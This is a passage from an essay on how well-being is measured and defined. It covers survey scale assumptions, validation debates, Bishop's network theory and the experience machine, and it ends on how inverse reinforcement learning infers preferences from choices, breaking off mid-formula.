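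Some researchers prefer people's evaluations of their lives to measures of feeling, because the evaluations correlate more strongly with income, good government and freedom. But measures of feeling correlate more strongly with being treated with respect, having friends to count on and learning new things. We can't tell from these correlations which measure of well-being is better unless we already have some idea of what well-being is. If hedonism is true, perhaps well-being doesn't depend very much on people's circumstances.

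Avoiding theory can also lead researchers to ask the wrong questions. In the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule, a popular measure of mood, people rate how far each of twenty words applies to them. The list includes "attentive", "alert" and "strong", but not joy, sadness, tranquillity or stress. Its developers started with a long list of English mood words and used factor analysis to remove those that added little statistically. That procedure doesn't favour the feelings that matter most, so a person who is calm and joyful but not especially alert could get a poor score.

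Alexandrova and Haybron propose that researchers also assess "normative validity", meaning how far a measure respects what is important about the thing it measures. At the very least, it should count against a measure if no theory of well-being treats what it measures as important. This mild requirement would make researchers state their assumptions, but it would not help them with the choice they most need to make, between life satisfaction and happiness, because both would pass.

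### Can correlations correct a theory of well-being?

Alexandrova was more hopeful in her 2017 book, *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being*, where she argued that construct validation, done properly, can justify confidence in measures of well-being. She also proposed that scientists could use "mid-level" theories of what well-being is for a particular group, such as children or people with cancer, instead of one theory for all human beings.

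Lange and Grünbaum (2023), in *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising*, argue that her defence works only if data can lead us to revise a theory of well-being, a condition many philosophers reject. Validation tests a questionnaire and the theory behind it together, so when an expected correlation fails to appear, either could be at fault. Passing the test should therefore raise our confidence only if failing it could have led us to change the theory.

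Their example is a theory that students' well-being consists in developing their intellectual abilities. Researchers build a scale around it that asks about self-discovery. The theory predicts that high scorers will be less prone to depression, but they are not. Meanwhile, a rival scale based on hedonism produces the correlations that its theory predicts. By the usual logic of validation, this is a reason to think that students' well-being is a matter of pleasure. But a philosopher who accepts the first theory may not be persuaded. She arrived at it by considering imaginary cases and counterexamples, as moral philosophers generally do, and she never thought that a survey could refute it. She will say that the hedonistic scale is a good measure of something other than well-being.

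Lange and Grünbaum see a dilemma in validating well-being questionnaires. If researchers can use survey data to revise theories of what is good for people, they seem to be settling a question about value by looking at correlations. If they can't, they have no way to use validation to answer someone who doubts that the questionnaires measure well-being at all. Lange and Grünbaum don't choose between the two. They also doubt that Alexandrova's mid-level theories avoid the problem, because someone could equally insist on settling what is good for children by reflection alone.

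The dilemma is less damaging to much everyday research than it seems. Lange and Grünbaum accept that even a philosopher who lets no survey influence her theory of well-being can use validation to find the best way to measure well-being as she understands it. A hedonist can use it to choose between two measures of pleasure, but not to persuade anyone else that pleasure is what counts. Some philosophers do think data can help show what well-being is, including those who believe it is itself a network of causes.

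### What a model inherits from its questionnaire

Machine learning adds one more link to this chain. *The Measurement-Entitlement Gap* (2026) considers a company that wants to measure its employees' engagement by analysing their messages instead of sending out questionnaires. The model must still learn from past questionnaire scores, so it picks up any lasting errors in them, such as employees' habit of exaggerating their enthusiasm. The paper calls this the "invasive proxy paradox": the company reads everyone's messages to be more objective than a questionnaire, but the questionnaire still determines what the model predicts.

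High accuracy does surprisingly little to rule out these inherited errors. Suppose a model's predictions *M* have a correlation of 0.80 with a satisfaction questionnaire *Q*, as those of Kjell and colleagues did, and that *Q* has a correlation of 0.43 with some independent check *W*, like the interviews in Illinois. The correlation between *M* and *W* must then lie within

*r*(*M*,*Q*) × *r*(*Q*,*W*) ± √[(1 − *r*(*M*,*Q*)²)(1 − *r*(*Q*,*W*)²)]

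which here runs from −0.20 to 0.89. If the model has picked up the part of the questionnaire that agrees with the interviews, it could be a better guide to them than the questionnaire is. If it has picked up mainly the habit of ticking high numbers, it could be useless. The only way to find out is to compare the predictions with the interviews directly.

Philosophers of science have made the same point about machine learning in general. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, argue that a test score measures at best how a model performs on a particular dataset and task, and that any broader scientific conclusion needs further assumptions. Mussgnug (2022), in *The Predictive Reframing of Machine Learning Applications*, thinks the habit of calling every output a "prediction" has made this easy to forget. Mussgnug's main example is estimating poverty with machine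 learning, a measurement problem that researchers turn into a prediction problem when they train a model to match existing figures.

### Does a 7 mean the same thing for everyone?

Even when a questionnaire asks about the right subject, it is unclear what its scores mean. The Happier Lives Institute describes a person's answer as depending on how she feels and on the "reporting function" she uses to turn that feeling into a number. Researchers who average the answers usually assume that this function is linear, so that each step on the scale stands for an equal change in feeling, and that it is the same for everybody. But a survey records only the resulting numbers, so researchers can't test either assumption from the answers alone.

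Which of two groups is happier on average can depend on the first assumption. For example, everyone in group A might answer 2 on a three-point scale, while half of group B answer 1 and half answer 3. We know from the survey that a 3 is better than a 2 and a 2 is better than a 1, but not by how much. The table gives each group's average happiness under three ways of assigning values to the answers.

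| Value of answers 1, 2 and 3 | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 3 | 2.5 |

If the steps between answers are equal, groups A and B are equally happy on average. If the top step is larger, B is happier on average, and if the bottom step is larger, A is. The answers are the same in all three cases, and each set of values keeps them in the right order.

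In *The sad truth about happiness scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) show that the problem is quite general. Each answer covers a range of feelings, and Bond told Purdue University (2019) that people in the same category may differ in intensity in ways that these studies can't measure. So a group in which half answer 2 and half answer 3 isn't necessarily happier than group A. Everyone in A might be near the top of the range for 2, and those who answer 2 in the other group near the bottom. Without further assumptions, we could be sure that one group was happier only if nobody in it gave the lowest answer and nobody in the other group gave the highest, because there is no limit to how bad the lowest or how good the highest might be. Even that would not always be enough. Bond and Lang think real data are unlikely ever to meet the conditions.

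Economists usually get round this by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. They then estimate the mean and the variance (a measure of spread) from the share of people who give each answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, while B has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 1.44. A looks happier. But the answers are just as compatible with a scale on which true happiness is *eʰ* rather than *h*, since this keeps everybody in the same order. The average of *eʰ* is

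exp(mean + variance / 2)

which comes to 4.48 for A and 4.57 for B, so now B looks happier. Bond and Lang show that some transformation of this kind can reverse any such ranking unless the two variances are exactly equal.

In a companion paper, *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results*, Bond and Lang replicated nine well-known findings, on subjects such as marriage, disability and the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. None held up without assumptions about how happiness is distributed. One was the dip in satisfaction in middle age, which the algorithms of Oparina and colleagues also found. Those algorithms can find a curve of any shape, but they average the answers as given, so they can't show whether the steps between points on the scale are equal. Bond and Lang's tests also consistently rejected the hypothesis that different people use the same reporting function.

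Some findings are more fragile than others, since a slight distortion of the scale could reverse some while only an implausible one could reverse others. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) examined which well-being results can change sign when researchers stretch or squeeze the scale. Reversals were about 7 or 8 percentage points less likely for variables that change over a person's life than for fixed characteristics, and they were harder to produce.

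### Ratings and what people do next

A more direct reply is that people's ratings predict what they do. Caspar Kaiser, who also worked on the three-country study, and Andrew Oswald tested this in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (2022), using surveys that followed people in Germany, the UK and Australia for 20 to 34 years. They compared how people rated their housing, partner, job or health in one year with whether they had moved house, separated, changed jobs or gone to hospital by the next. In every case, the lower the rating, the more likely the event. People who gave their job a 6 out of 7 had only a 10% chance of quitting, according to Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships*.

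In nine of twelve comparisons, the single rating predicted these events better than income, education, marital status and other economic and social facts combined. The margins were often tiny. For moving house in Germany, the R-squared was 0.091 with the rating and 0.089 with the other facts, and both models also adjusted for lasting differences between people. The comparison for hospital visits included no objective facts about health.

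The shape of the relationship matters more for the dispute with Bond and Lang. It was fairly close to a straight line, so each step down the scale raised the chance of leaving by a similar amount. If people who answered 1, 2 and 3 about their jobs quit at rates of 30%, 20% and 10%, it would be natural to think the steps are about equal, in which case groups A and B would tie.

This is good evidence that the numbers are not arbitrary, but it doesn't quite establish that the steps between them are equal. A straight line between ratings and quitting could also come from two curves that cancel out, one relating ratings to satisfaction and the other relating satisfaction to quitting. If the step from 2 to 3 stood for twice as much satisfaction as the step from 1 to 2, quitting would still fall evenly as long as each bit of extra satisfaction had half as much effect over the higher step. Kaiser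 and Oswald can fairly answer that it would be odd for the curves to cancel out in four areas of life and three countries. But in all of those settings, one might expect extra satisfaction to have less effect on people who are already fairly content.

Their main tests also follow the same people over time. They show that when Ines's rating of her job drops from 8 to 4, she becomes more likely to leave, but not that her 8 means the same as her neighbour's 8, which comparisons between groups or countries require. A job rating also doesn't measure how someone rates their life as a whole. On life ratings, Scientific American also mentions a 2001 study in which people who rated their lives lower had a higher risk of suicide over the next 20 years.

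### Health and death as yardsticks

Lang told Medical Xpress (2019) that governments should instead look at suicide, longevity, illness and environmental damage. A year of life has a fixed length, so if people in one country live longer on average than people in another, changing the scale cannot reverse that ranking.

But someone still has to decide that living longer is good. Few people would dispute that, so longevity is a reasonable outcome to use for the causal claim, which is about what brings about things that people already agree are good. It still isn't a measure of well-being. A hedonist thinks an extra year is good only if it contains more pleasure than pain, while a desire theorist will ask whether the person wanted it.

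The problem of unequal steps also returns when researchers combine two outcomes. Suppose people in one country live to 82 and spend their last ten years in poor health, while people in another live to 80 and spend only their last five that way. If a year in poor health is worth 0.9 of a healthy one, the first country does better, with the equivalent of 81 healthy years against 79.5. If it is worth 0.5, the second does better, with 77.5 against 77. Medical records don't contain the right weight. Researchers could ask people how bad their illness is, but then they would be using ratings again.

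Biological measures face a similar difficulty. Kaiser and Oswald point out that scientists can conclude they are observing happiness in some part of the brain only if they first assume that people's reports of happiness mean something. They add that ratings also predict how long people live, but that this shows only that the answers are not random numbers.

Even a model that predicts a plain medical outcome may predict the wrong thing. In *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, Tal (2023) argues that the outcome in the data often differs subtly from the one decision makers have in mind. Doctors usually want to know what would happen to a patient under some course of action, while the records show what did happen. If doctors give the sickest patients the most intensive care and most of them survive, a model trained on survival could rate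 those patients as low-risk. A hospital that used these ratings to decide who needs intensive care would then withhold it from patients who need it to survive.

### Asking people what to measure

These choices about scales and weights all arise because well-being is a thick concept. *Democratising Measurement* (Alexandrova and Fabian, 2022) uses Elizabeth Anderson's definition of a thick concept, which has three conditions. First, facts guide how people apply the concept, as when a parent watches a child's behaviour to see whether she is doing well. Second, applying it supports conclusions about what to do. Third, people's interests and values determine which things fall under it. So someone who designs a well-being scale, unlike someone who makes a thermometer, has to judge what is good for people as well as get the facts right.

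Researchers could try to avoid the judgement by using "well-being" as a technical term for a score on their scale. Physicists gave "mass" a technical meaning that no longer matches ordinary usage, and nobody complains. Alexandrova and Fabian accept such redefinition for highly theoretical work. But they argue that once research affects policy, scientists have a responsibility to study what matters to the public and to prevent misuse of their results, and that redefining the word evades this responsibility.

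Researchers could also make the judgement themselves and defend it, as many do. Alexandrova and Fabian reply that no definition is clearly the best and that scientists aren't the only experts on the good life. They also worry about coercion. For example, economists in Britain who found that mental illness was the strongest determinant of life satisfaction recommended more cognitive behavioural therapy, and the same reasoning can lead to rules that make unemployed people attend therapy to keep their benefits.

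Defenders of life satisfaction say that the measure avoids imposing anyone's values, because each person can judge her life by whatever she considers important. Alexandrova and Fabian answer that nobody asked people whether satisfaction is a fair summary of what they care about, or whether a ten-point scale captures it. Mitchell and Alexandrova (2020), in *Well-Being and Pluralism*, suspect that the measure is popular largely because it is convenient. It takes a single question, which many large surveys already include. This also makes it an attractive label for training machine learning models.

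Alexandrova and Fabian want researchers to design measures with the people measured and the organisations that will use them, which they call co-production. They tried it with Turn2us, a British charity for people in financial hardship that wanted to know whether its clients were "thriving". They first surveyed 1,550 of the charity's users. A working group of academics, charity staff and people who had been through financial hardship then held 23 interviews with one another and agreed on an account of thriving. Twelve more people with experience of hardship suggested changes, mostly to the wording, and the researchers asked the charity's users to endorse the result in a second survey.

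When Alexandrova and Fabian wrote the paper, the group had a definition and some possible questions but no validated scale. The project therefore shows that people can define a concept like this together, but it doesn't solve the problem of turning that concept into comparable numbers. Co-production also seems to need the same scrutiny as other methods. Turn2us had found standard questions about subjective well-being too insensitive to the changes that its help made in people's circumstances. The questions may well be at fault, but the charity would have found the same thing if its help had made little difference to how people's lives were going, and an organisation has an obvious interest in concluding that the questions are at fault.

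A definition made for people in financial hardship in Britain won't work for ranking countries either. The World Happiness Report, which publishes the best-known ranking, uses the same kind of ladder question as the American survey in the three-country study, without specifying what should count as well-being. *Between Thickness and Comparability* argues that this question sacrifices content for comparability, and proposes adding a few explicit dimensions of a good life, shown side by side, so that people can see the value judgements and dispute them.

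Co-production would help with the complaint that models impose their designers' values. If a company trained a model on answers to a questionnaire that its employees had helped to write, the model would still reproduce the questionnaire's faults, but the employees would have had a say in what it predicts. Their definition of well-being might still be wrong. Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, argues that the legitimacy of the science doesn't depend on having the correct definition, and that it is enough to make the value judgements openly and include the people they affect. But a group can agree on a definition after a long and fair discussion and still leave out something that would make their lives better, especially if none of them has ever had it, like the monk who has never seen another life.

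## Could data help decide what well-being is?

A group can agree on a definition of well-being and still be wrong only if there is a fact about what well-being is. The philosopher Michael Bishop thinks well-being is a real condition that people can be in, and that scientists can learn what it is by studying people's lives. If he is right, patterns in data could favour one theory of well-being over another, as well as show what causes well-being under a definition already chosen.

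### Bishop's network theory

Bishop introduced his theory in *The Network Theory of Well-Being* (2012) and defended it at length in his book *The Good Life* (2015). He starts with an imaginary woman, Felicity, who has a happy relationship, close friends, a sport she enjoys and a successful career. These good things support each other. Her optimism helps her succeed at work, and success makes her more optimistic. Her friends' support makes her more trusting and outgoing, so she becomes a better friend to them. Bishop calls such a self-sustaining web a positive causal network, and thinks well-being is the state of being in one.

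Such a network consists of a person's feelings, attitudes, behaviour, traits and successes in the world, which tend to sustain one another. The network counts as positive if relatively many of its parts feel good, lead to things that feel good, or are things she or her culture values. In a blog post, *Feelin' Groovy*, Bishop gives the example of Scrooge, who sullenly and mechanically keeps getting richer. His successes lead to more successes, but that alone doesn't give him well-being.

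How much well-being someone has depends mainly on how robust her network is, meaning how long it would last and in how wide a range of circumstances. People without a full network can still be better or worse off, because they may have fragments of one. A fragment is anything that could be a significant link in a positive network for someone with that person's character and goals. A friend is a fragment for most people, but not for Bishop's misanthrope Arthur, who cannot thrive in close relationships.

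Byrd (2019), in *Causal Network Accounts of Ill-being*, applies the same idea to depression. A person might do badly at work and brood about it. Brooding saps her motivation, so she misses work and does worse. Early on, a weekend away might break the cycle, but past some threshold a change that small no longer helps.

### Inference to the best explanation

Bishop uses a form of argument common in science, which is to accept whichever hypothesis would best explain the evidence. His evidence includes ordinary judgements about who is doing well and the findings of positive psychology, which studies what goes right in people's lives. Philosophers' judgements conflict, and each theory best fits the judgements of its own defenders, so Bishop doesn't claim that his theory fits them better than its rivals do. He hopes to "battle to a draw" on the judgements and to explain the psychological findings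 better.

To show that the science favors his theory, Bishop has to say what positive psychologists are studying. Their own definitions tend to be either very vague or long lists of traits and feelings. Bishop thinks they are studying positive causal networks. In experiments, people in a good mood are more likely to start a conversation with a stranger. Other people judge happy people to be friendlier and more competent, and outgoing people report more positive feelings ten years later. Together, such findings suggest a loop in which good moods and sociability reinforce each other. If psychologists who study well-being are in fact studying well-being, and they are studying these networks, then well-being seems to be the networks.

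Brown and Potter (2024), in *Integrating the Philosophy and Psychology of Well-Being*, point out a gap in this argument. Psychologists might study the networks because they cause or accompany well-being. Similarly, a scientist can spend a career researching lung cancer by studying smoking, which is a cause of the disease rather than the disease itself.

In *The Good Life*, a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Dan Haybron admires the theory but raises a different problem. We are supposed to accept the theory because it makes better sense of a branch of psychology, but that has no obvious connection with what is worth wanting. If a mother wants her daughter to flourish in the way Aristotle described, it is unclear why the research interests of psychologists should change her mind. Bishop might reply, in the spirit of moral naturalism, that people already care about these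 networks under the name "well-being" and that science just gives them a clearer picture of what they care about. But Haybron would also like the theory to show why people's concern for well-being is justified.

Bishop's argument is an inference to the best explanation, a form of argument that some philosophers distrust. Woodward (2025), in *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, rejects it and contrasts it with inference to the only explanation, which requires evidence that rules out the rival explanations. Bishop's case falls far short of that standard, because the evidence has not ruled out hedonism, desire theories or objective list theories.

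### Finding loops in data

A learning algorithm could help with the empirical part of the theory. Bishop pieced together his account of the friendship network from separate studies, and he calls it idealised and incomplete. An algorithm could search for the whole network in data on one set of people, and might find loops that nobody had suspected.

The simplest version has two variables. Let *F* be the quality of someone's friendships and *J* her joy, both measured each month as differences from her usual level:

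*F*ₜ₊₁ = *aF*ₜ + *bJ*ₜ + error

*J*ₜ₊₁ = *cJ*ₜ + *dF*ₜ + error

*a* and *c* measure how much friendship and joy each persist on their own, and *b* and *d* measure how much each promotes the other. Friendship and joy sustain each other only if *b* and *d* are both above zero. Suppose *a* and *c* are 0.5 and good luck raises both friendship and joy by one point. If *b* and *d* are zero, only an eighth of that gain remains after three months. If they are 0.3, 80% of the gain carries over each month, so about half remains after three. The loop makes the gain last longer, which is part of what Bishop means by robustness.

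To estimate these numbers, researchers have to question the same people repeatedly, because they can't tell from a single survey which way the causes run. For example, a survey might find that joy and confidence go together in general but not among people whose friendships are equally good. This pattern would appear if joy improved friendships, which then built confidence, if confidence improved friendships, which then brought joy, or if friendships produced both. *Operationalizing Longitudinal Causal Discovery Under Real-World Workflow Constraints* (2026) describes the same problem in health records when researchers ignore the order of events.

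Even so, much of the research on well-being networks measures people only once. One of Bishop's main examples is the hypothesis that good moods widen the range of things people think of doing, which helps them build friendships, skills and other resources that lead to more good moods. *Testing the validity of the broaden-and build theory of positive emotions* looked for these links in 614 people, but measured them only once and purposely made no causal claims.

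Studies that follow people over time have had mixed results. *Connecting the dots* describes one with 151 participants in which feeling satisfied seemed to trigger cheerfulness and other aspects of well-being. In *Livin' La Vida Sola*, a study of 389 middle-aged adults who lived alone, the diversity of people's social networks changed along with their life satisfaction and loneliness, but it didn't reliably predict either of them later on, nor did they reliably predict it. There may be no loop, or the loop may take less time than the gaps between surveys, or it may depend on the quality of people's friendships rather than the diversity of their contacts.

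Hidden causes make the task harder still. For example, a person's temperament might improve both her friendships and her mood. *Exploring Causality for HRI* (2025) searched for causal links in data on people talking to a robotic well-being coach, but could determine the direction of few of them. The researchers suspect hidden causes, such as each person's mood that day. Newer algorithms can allow for both hidden causes and loops. *Bayesian Causal Discovery with Cycles and Latent Confounders* (2025) applied one to data on people with HIV and found that physical symptoms and negative feelings reinforced each other. However, the algorithm assumes that effects are linear and add up. A stable linear model has only one resting level for each person, so it can't represent Byrd's threshold, below which a person stays down.

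A network that is accurate on average may also fail to describe any individual. *An idiographic network approach to modeling daily loneliness and paranoia in psychosis* estimated a separate network for each of seven people. In two of them, avoiding others was linked to approaching others, but in opposite directions. A proper test of Bishop's theory would therefore need frequent measurements of many parts of life, from many people, over years. Some of those people would have to suffer setbacks, because a robust network is one that survives them.

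An algorithm also can't distinguish a good loop from a bad one. Suppose Ines scrolls late because she is too tired to do anything else, and is tired because she scrolled late the night before. Her loop could be as robust as Felicity's. To call it a rut, we need Bishop's test of positivity, which relies on good feelings and on what people value, much as the older theories do. In another post, *A Fine Mess*, Bishop says he perhaps should have given the networks a normatively neutral name. A neutral name would have made the empirical claim clearer, but he would still have needed the test to connect the networks with well-being.

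### Why friendship can't choose between the theories

Suppose researchers collect this data and find that friendship and happiness sustain each other. Hedonists would have expected that, since friends are a great source of pleasure. So would desire theorists, because most people want friends and enjoy getting what they want. People who put friendship on an objective list think it is good in itself, but they can agree that it is also enjoyable. The finding is about equally likely whichever theory is true, so it barely favours any of them over the others. Haybron similarly says that the existence of positive causal networks is consistent with any theory of well-being.

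The problem is not specific to friendship. Let *p* be the amount of pleasure in someone's life, *d* how far she gets what she wants, and *f* how good her friendships are. Each theory is a rule for converting such facts into an amount of well-being, *W*:

Hedonism: *W* = *p*

Desire theory: *W* = *d*

An objective list: *W* = *αp* + *βf* + …

A data set could contain *p*, *d* and *f* for millions of people, and an algorithm could learn precisely how they are related. But the data set would have no column for *W*, and any relationship between *p*, *d* and *f* is compatible with all three rules.

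Bishop's network theory is a partial exception, because it is open to an empirical challenge that hedonism isn't. If most lives turned out to have no loops and to be just "one damned thing after another", as Haybron puts it, it would be hard to believe that well-being consists in loops. Finding loops must therefore support the theory, but only slightly if loops are also likely on rival theories. If a hedonist thinks there is a 90% chance that such loops exist, finding them favours the network theory over hedonism by a ratio of at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1. A thorough search that found none would count heavily against the network theory, so data could refute it much more easily than establish it.

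### The experience machine

The theories disagree about cases in which someone has pleasure without the other things people care about. In Bishop's version of Nozick's experience machine, Richard and Anthony have exactly the same experiences, but Anthony is really living the life he seems to be living, while Richard is hooked up to a machine that stimulates his brain. Hedonists have to say that the two are equally well off. Most philosophers think Anthony is better off. A desire theorist can say that he really gets what he wants, and a list theorist can say that he really has friends. On Bishop's theory, Anthony is also better off, because he has successful dealings with the world as well as pleasant experiences.

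No survey includes anyone like Richard, and adding him wouldn't help much. He would give the same satisfaction score as Anthony, and the laboratory's records would show that he was attached to a machine. Hedonists and their critics would accept both facts and still disagree about whether the machine matters. The same problem arises in real cases, such as a man who is happily married because he never learns of his wife's affair. A data set could record both his happiness and the affair without showing whether the affair makes his life worse.

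Researchers can, however, collect data on what people think about such cases. According to Prinzing's *How to Study Well-Being* (2021), about 80% of people say they would stay in the real world. But many of them may simply prefer the life they already have. One way to remove this bias is to tell people that they have been in the machine all along and ask whether they would leave. When researchers changed the story to remove the bias, about half chose the machine.

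Brown and Potter find a flaw in the experiments that seem to defend hedonism against its most famous counterexample. The machine offers a more pleasant life than the real one, and people who reject hedonism can still think extra pleasure is worth having. Suppose someone believes that well-being is 0.7 × pleasure + 0.3 × contact with reality, each on a scale from 0 to 10. A life in the machine with a pleasure of 10 and no contact with reality scores 7. A real life with a pleasure of 5 and full contact with reality scores 6.5. This person will choose the machine without being a hedonist. A fair test has to make both lives equally pleasant.

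Brown and Potter also discuss a survey by Bronsteen and colleagues, who asked more than 2,300 people to rate how well imaginary lives were going, from 1 to 7. The researchers varied happiness, preference satisfaction and accomplishment separately, so some participants judged people who had accomplished a great deal but were unhappy. All three features affected the ratings, and happiness had the largest effect. This design separates the theories much better than data on real lives, where these features tend to occur together. Brown and Potter worry that the samples were too small, with about 46 people for each combination in the first study, and that people recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, aren't representative. But even a perfect version of the survey would directly show only what people believe about well-being. To treat those beliefs as evidence about well-being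 itself, we would have to assume that people are more likely to value accomplishment if it really is good for them.

Data can also test factual claims that philosophers use in their arguments. An old objection to hedonism is that the pleasures of a hot bath and a good novel have no feeling in common, so there is no single thing for hedonists to call good. Prinzing thinks research on emotion has found a common element, and notes that the philosopher Roger Crisp has cited this research in reply to the objection. If Prinzing is right, the objection fails, but hedonists still have to show that nothing except pleasure is good for people.

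### Theory first, evidence first, or both together

*A Reformed Division of Labor for the Science of Well-Being* (Fumagalli, 2022) compares three views of how philosophers and scientists should share the work. On the theory-first view, philosophers say what well-being is and scientists then work out how to measure it. This avoids having to infer values from correlations, but philosophers have disagreed about well-being for thousands of years, and their theories are often too abstract to turn into measurements.

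Others would start from the evidence and let it shape the definition too. Fumagalli cites Bishop's book as an example, though Bishop also counts common sense as evidence. On this approach, it is hard to choose between measures that give different results. For example, Daniel Kahneman and Alan Krueger's U-index measures the proportion of time people spend in an unpleasant state. Unlike satisfaction scores, it doesn't require researchers to assume that the steps on a scale are equal. But very few people think their well-being is just a matter of spending less time in unpleasant states, and no amount of data on those states could show that they are mistaken.

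Coherentists, including Alexandrova, want researchers to adjust theories and measures of well-being until they fit each other, as physicists did with temperature. Fumagalli objects that several combinations of theory and evidence may fit equally well, and that psychologists and economists may settle on different ones. The comparison with temperature is also misleading, because deciding what well-being is requires judging what is worth having, and physicists didn't have to make that kind of judgment about heat.

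Fumagalli's own proposal is a more flexible version of the theory-first view. Philosophers' theories still determine what well-being is, but scientists may draw on several of them and take into account what they can measure. This is often enough for practical purposes, because theorists can agree that something is good for people while disagreeing about why. A hedonist thinks health is good because it makes people feel better, and a preference theorist thinks it is good because people want it, so both can support the same hospital. They may disagree about a policy that trades health for happiness. Fumagalli admits this, but replies that every approach has the same difficulty.

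Fumagalli also argues that ease of measurement has no bearing on what well-being is. People's actual preferences are easier to identify than the ones they would have if they were well informed, but that doesn't make it more plausible that well-being consists in satisfying their actual preferences. This seems right, and is a useful warning to anyone choosing a label for a model. But Fumagalli goes too far in denying that empirical research is directly relevant to defining well-being. Philosophers defend their definitions by appealing to judgements about cases such as the experience machine, and experiments can show that some of those judgements are biased.

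### Designing a concept instead

Prinzing doubts there is anything to discover in the way Bishop hopes. Scientists found out what water is by collecting samples and finding that they were all H₂O. Suppose researchers collect "samples" of people whose lives everyone considers good, and find that very high life satisfaction sets these people apart. We could still reasonably ask how good life satisfaction is, and whether there is more to a good life.

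Prinzing proposes that philosophers and scientists instead practice conceptual engineering, which means designing concepts of well-being for particular purposes and revising them as evidence comes in. A good concept would be measurable, precise, and suitable for evaluating how someone is doing, and it would pick out something that people can change through their own choices.

If Prinzing is right, there is still something to discover, because once people agree on a purpose, which concept serves it best is partly an empirical question. A sleep clinic, for instance, might want a concept of well-being that patients can apply to themselves and that reflects the benefits of treatment. Data could show whether daytime energy meets both conditions better than life satisfaction does. Bishop's networks might also make a good designed concept, even if they aren't what well-being really is, because people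 can often tell that they are in a rut and do something about it. Precise measurements would be expensive, though.

Data won't determine what the purpose should be. The company behind Ines's video feed could design a precise, measurable concept on which her well-being rises with every video she watches. We would need a view about what is good for her to object that this concept is unsuitable for evaluating how she is doing. Prinzing accepts that such judgements are unavoidable and therefore wants philosophers involved throughout.

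Brown and Potter aren't convinced that researchers need to replace the ordinary concept. They suggest building measures of particular aspects of well-being as people ordinarily understand it. They doubt that a concept of, say, workplace well-being would be worth caring about if it had no relation to how well people's lives were going overall.

Such a relation matters most when two specialised concepts conflict. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Philosophy of Well-Being*, Alexandrova says it would be a shame if development economists and developmental psychologists defined well-being in the same way. A reader asked how to choose between promoting well-being as the economists define it and as the psychologists do. The reply was that this would call for a new, more general concept, which people would have to justify on political and practical grounds rather than as the best theory of well-being.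 That might be enough for a government dividing a budget, but it would not help Ines much if she were trying to decide whether another hour of videos would be good for her.

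## Can a person's real preferences be recovered from what they do?

A desire theorist would tell Ines to start with what she wants. Other people can learn what she wants by asking her or by watching what she does, and economists have traditionally preferred to watch. In a 1948 paper, Paul Samuelson assumed that people choose rationally and worked backwards from their purchases to their preferences, an approach economists call revealed preference. If someone buys apples when she could have had pears for the same price, she presumably prefers apples.

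Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same idea to long sequences of decisions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a rule that scores each outcome by how much the agent wants it, and the agent learns by trial and error to maximise its reward. The inverse method starts from the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. This is useful when nobody knows how to write the reward function but someone can demonstrate the behaviour, as a cook can when scrambling eggs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Rawat and Rust (2026), reports that the largest published application they know of is Google Maps, where researchers inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved the overall quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

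Someone who uses inverse reinforcement learning to understand a person's preferences needs the inferred reward function to be right, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A route planner, by contrast, can give good directions even if its reward function misdescribes what drivers want.

### Cake, fruit and noise

People don't always choose the same thing, so researchers usually assume that they choose better options more often. In the standard noisy-choice model, the probability of choosing option *a* is

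P(*a*) = exp(*β* × *r*(*a*)) / Σ exp(*β* × *r*(*b*))

where *r* is the reward and the sum runs over all the options. The number *β* measures how reliably the person picks what she prefers. If it is zero she chooses at random, and if it is very large she almost always takes the best option. When a choice has later consequences, *r*(*a*) becomes the reward now plus the expected reward later, with later rewards usually counting for less. Economists have used this formula since the 1970s, and machine learning researchers later arrived at nearly the same model.

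Suppose someone who is regularly offered cake or fruit takes the cake 73% of the time. With two options, the formula becomes

P(cake) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β* × gap))

where the gap is the reward of cake minus the reward of fruit. The result is 73% whenever *β* times the gap is 1, and many pairs of numbers satisfy that.

| Reward gap | *β* | P(cake) | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% | She likes cake a little more and chooses fairly reliably |
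| 10 | 0.1 | 73% | She likes cake much more but chooses carelessly |
| −1 | −1 | 73% | She likes fruit more and tends to take what she likes less |

All three fit exactly, and watching her choose a million more times would only give us a more precise estimate of the 73%. Under the first two, she prefers cake, so the difference between them doesn't matter if we only want to know her order of preference. But it matters a great deal if two people want the last slice of cake, because we can't tell from their choices who wants it more. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel decisions, describes the same trade-off between the scale of the rewards and the amount of noise.

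The formula also depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so cake and fruit could be worth 5 and 4 to her, or −4 and −5. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) traces much of the ambiguity in inferred rewards to this fact. A person's choices can therefore show which option she prefers without showing whether any of her options are good.

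The formula also doesn't explain why she sometimes takes the fruit. Economists usually assume that she knows something the observer doesn't, such as how hungry she is, and picks the better option every time. Some machine learning methods treat the same variation as error. Both interpretations predict that she takes fruit 27% of the time, but under the first those choices are right and under the second they are mistakes.

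### Does Ines like running?

Sequences of decisions add another ambiguity, even if we assume that people mostly choose what they prefer. Suppose Ines runs in the evening and sleeps well afterwards. She might dislike the run (a reward of −1) and value the sleep (3), or enjoy the run (2) and not care about the sleep (0). If we ignore discounting, the run and the sleep add up to 2 either way, so both explanations predict the same behaviour.

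In general, researchers can replace a reward function *r* with

*r*′(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + *γ*E[*h*(*s*′)] − *h*(*s*)

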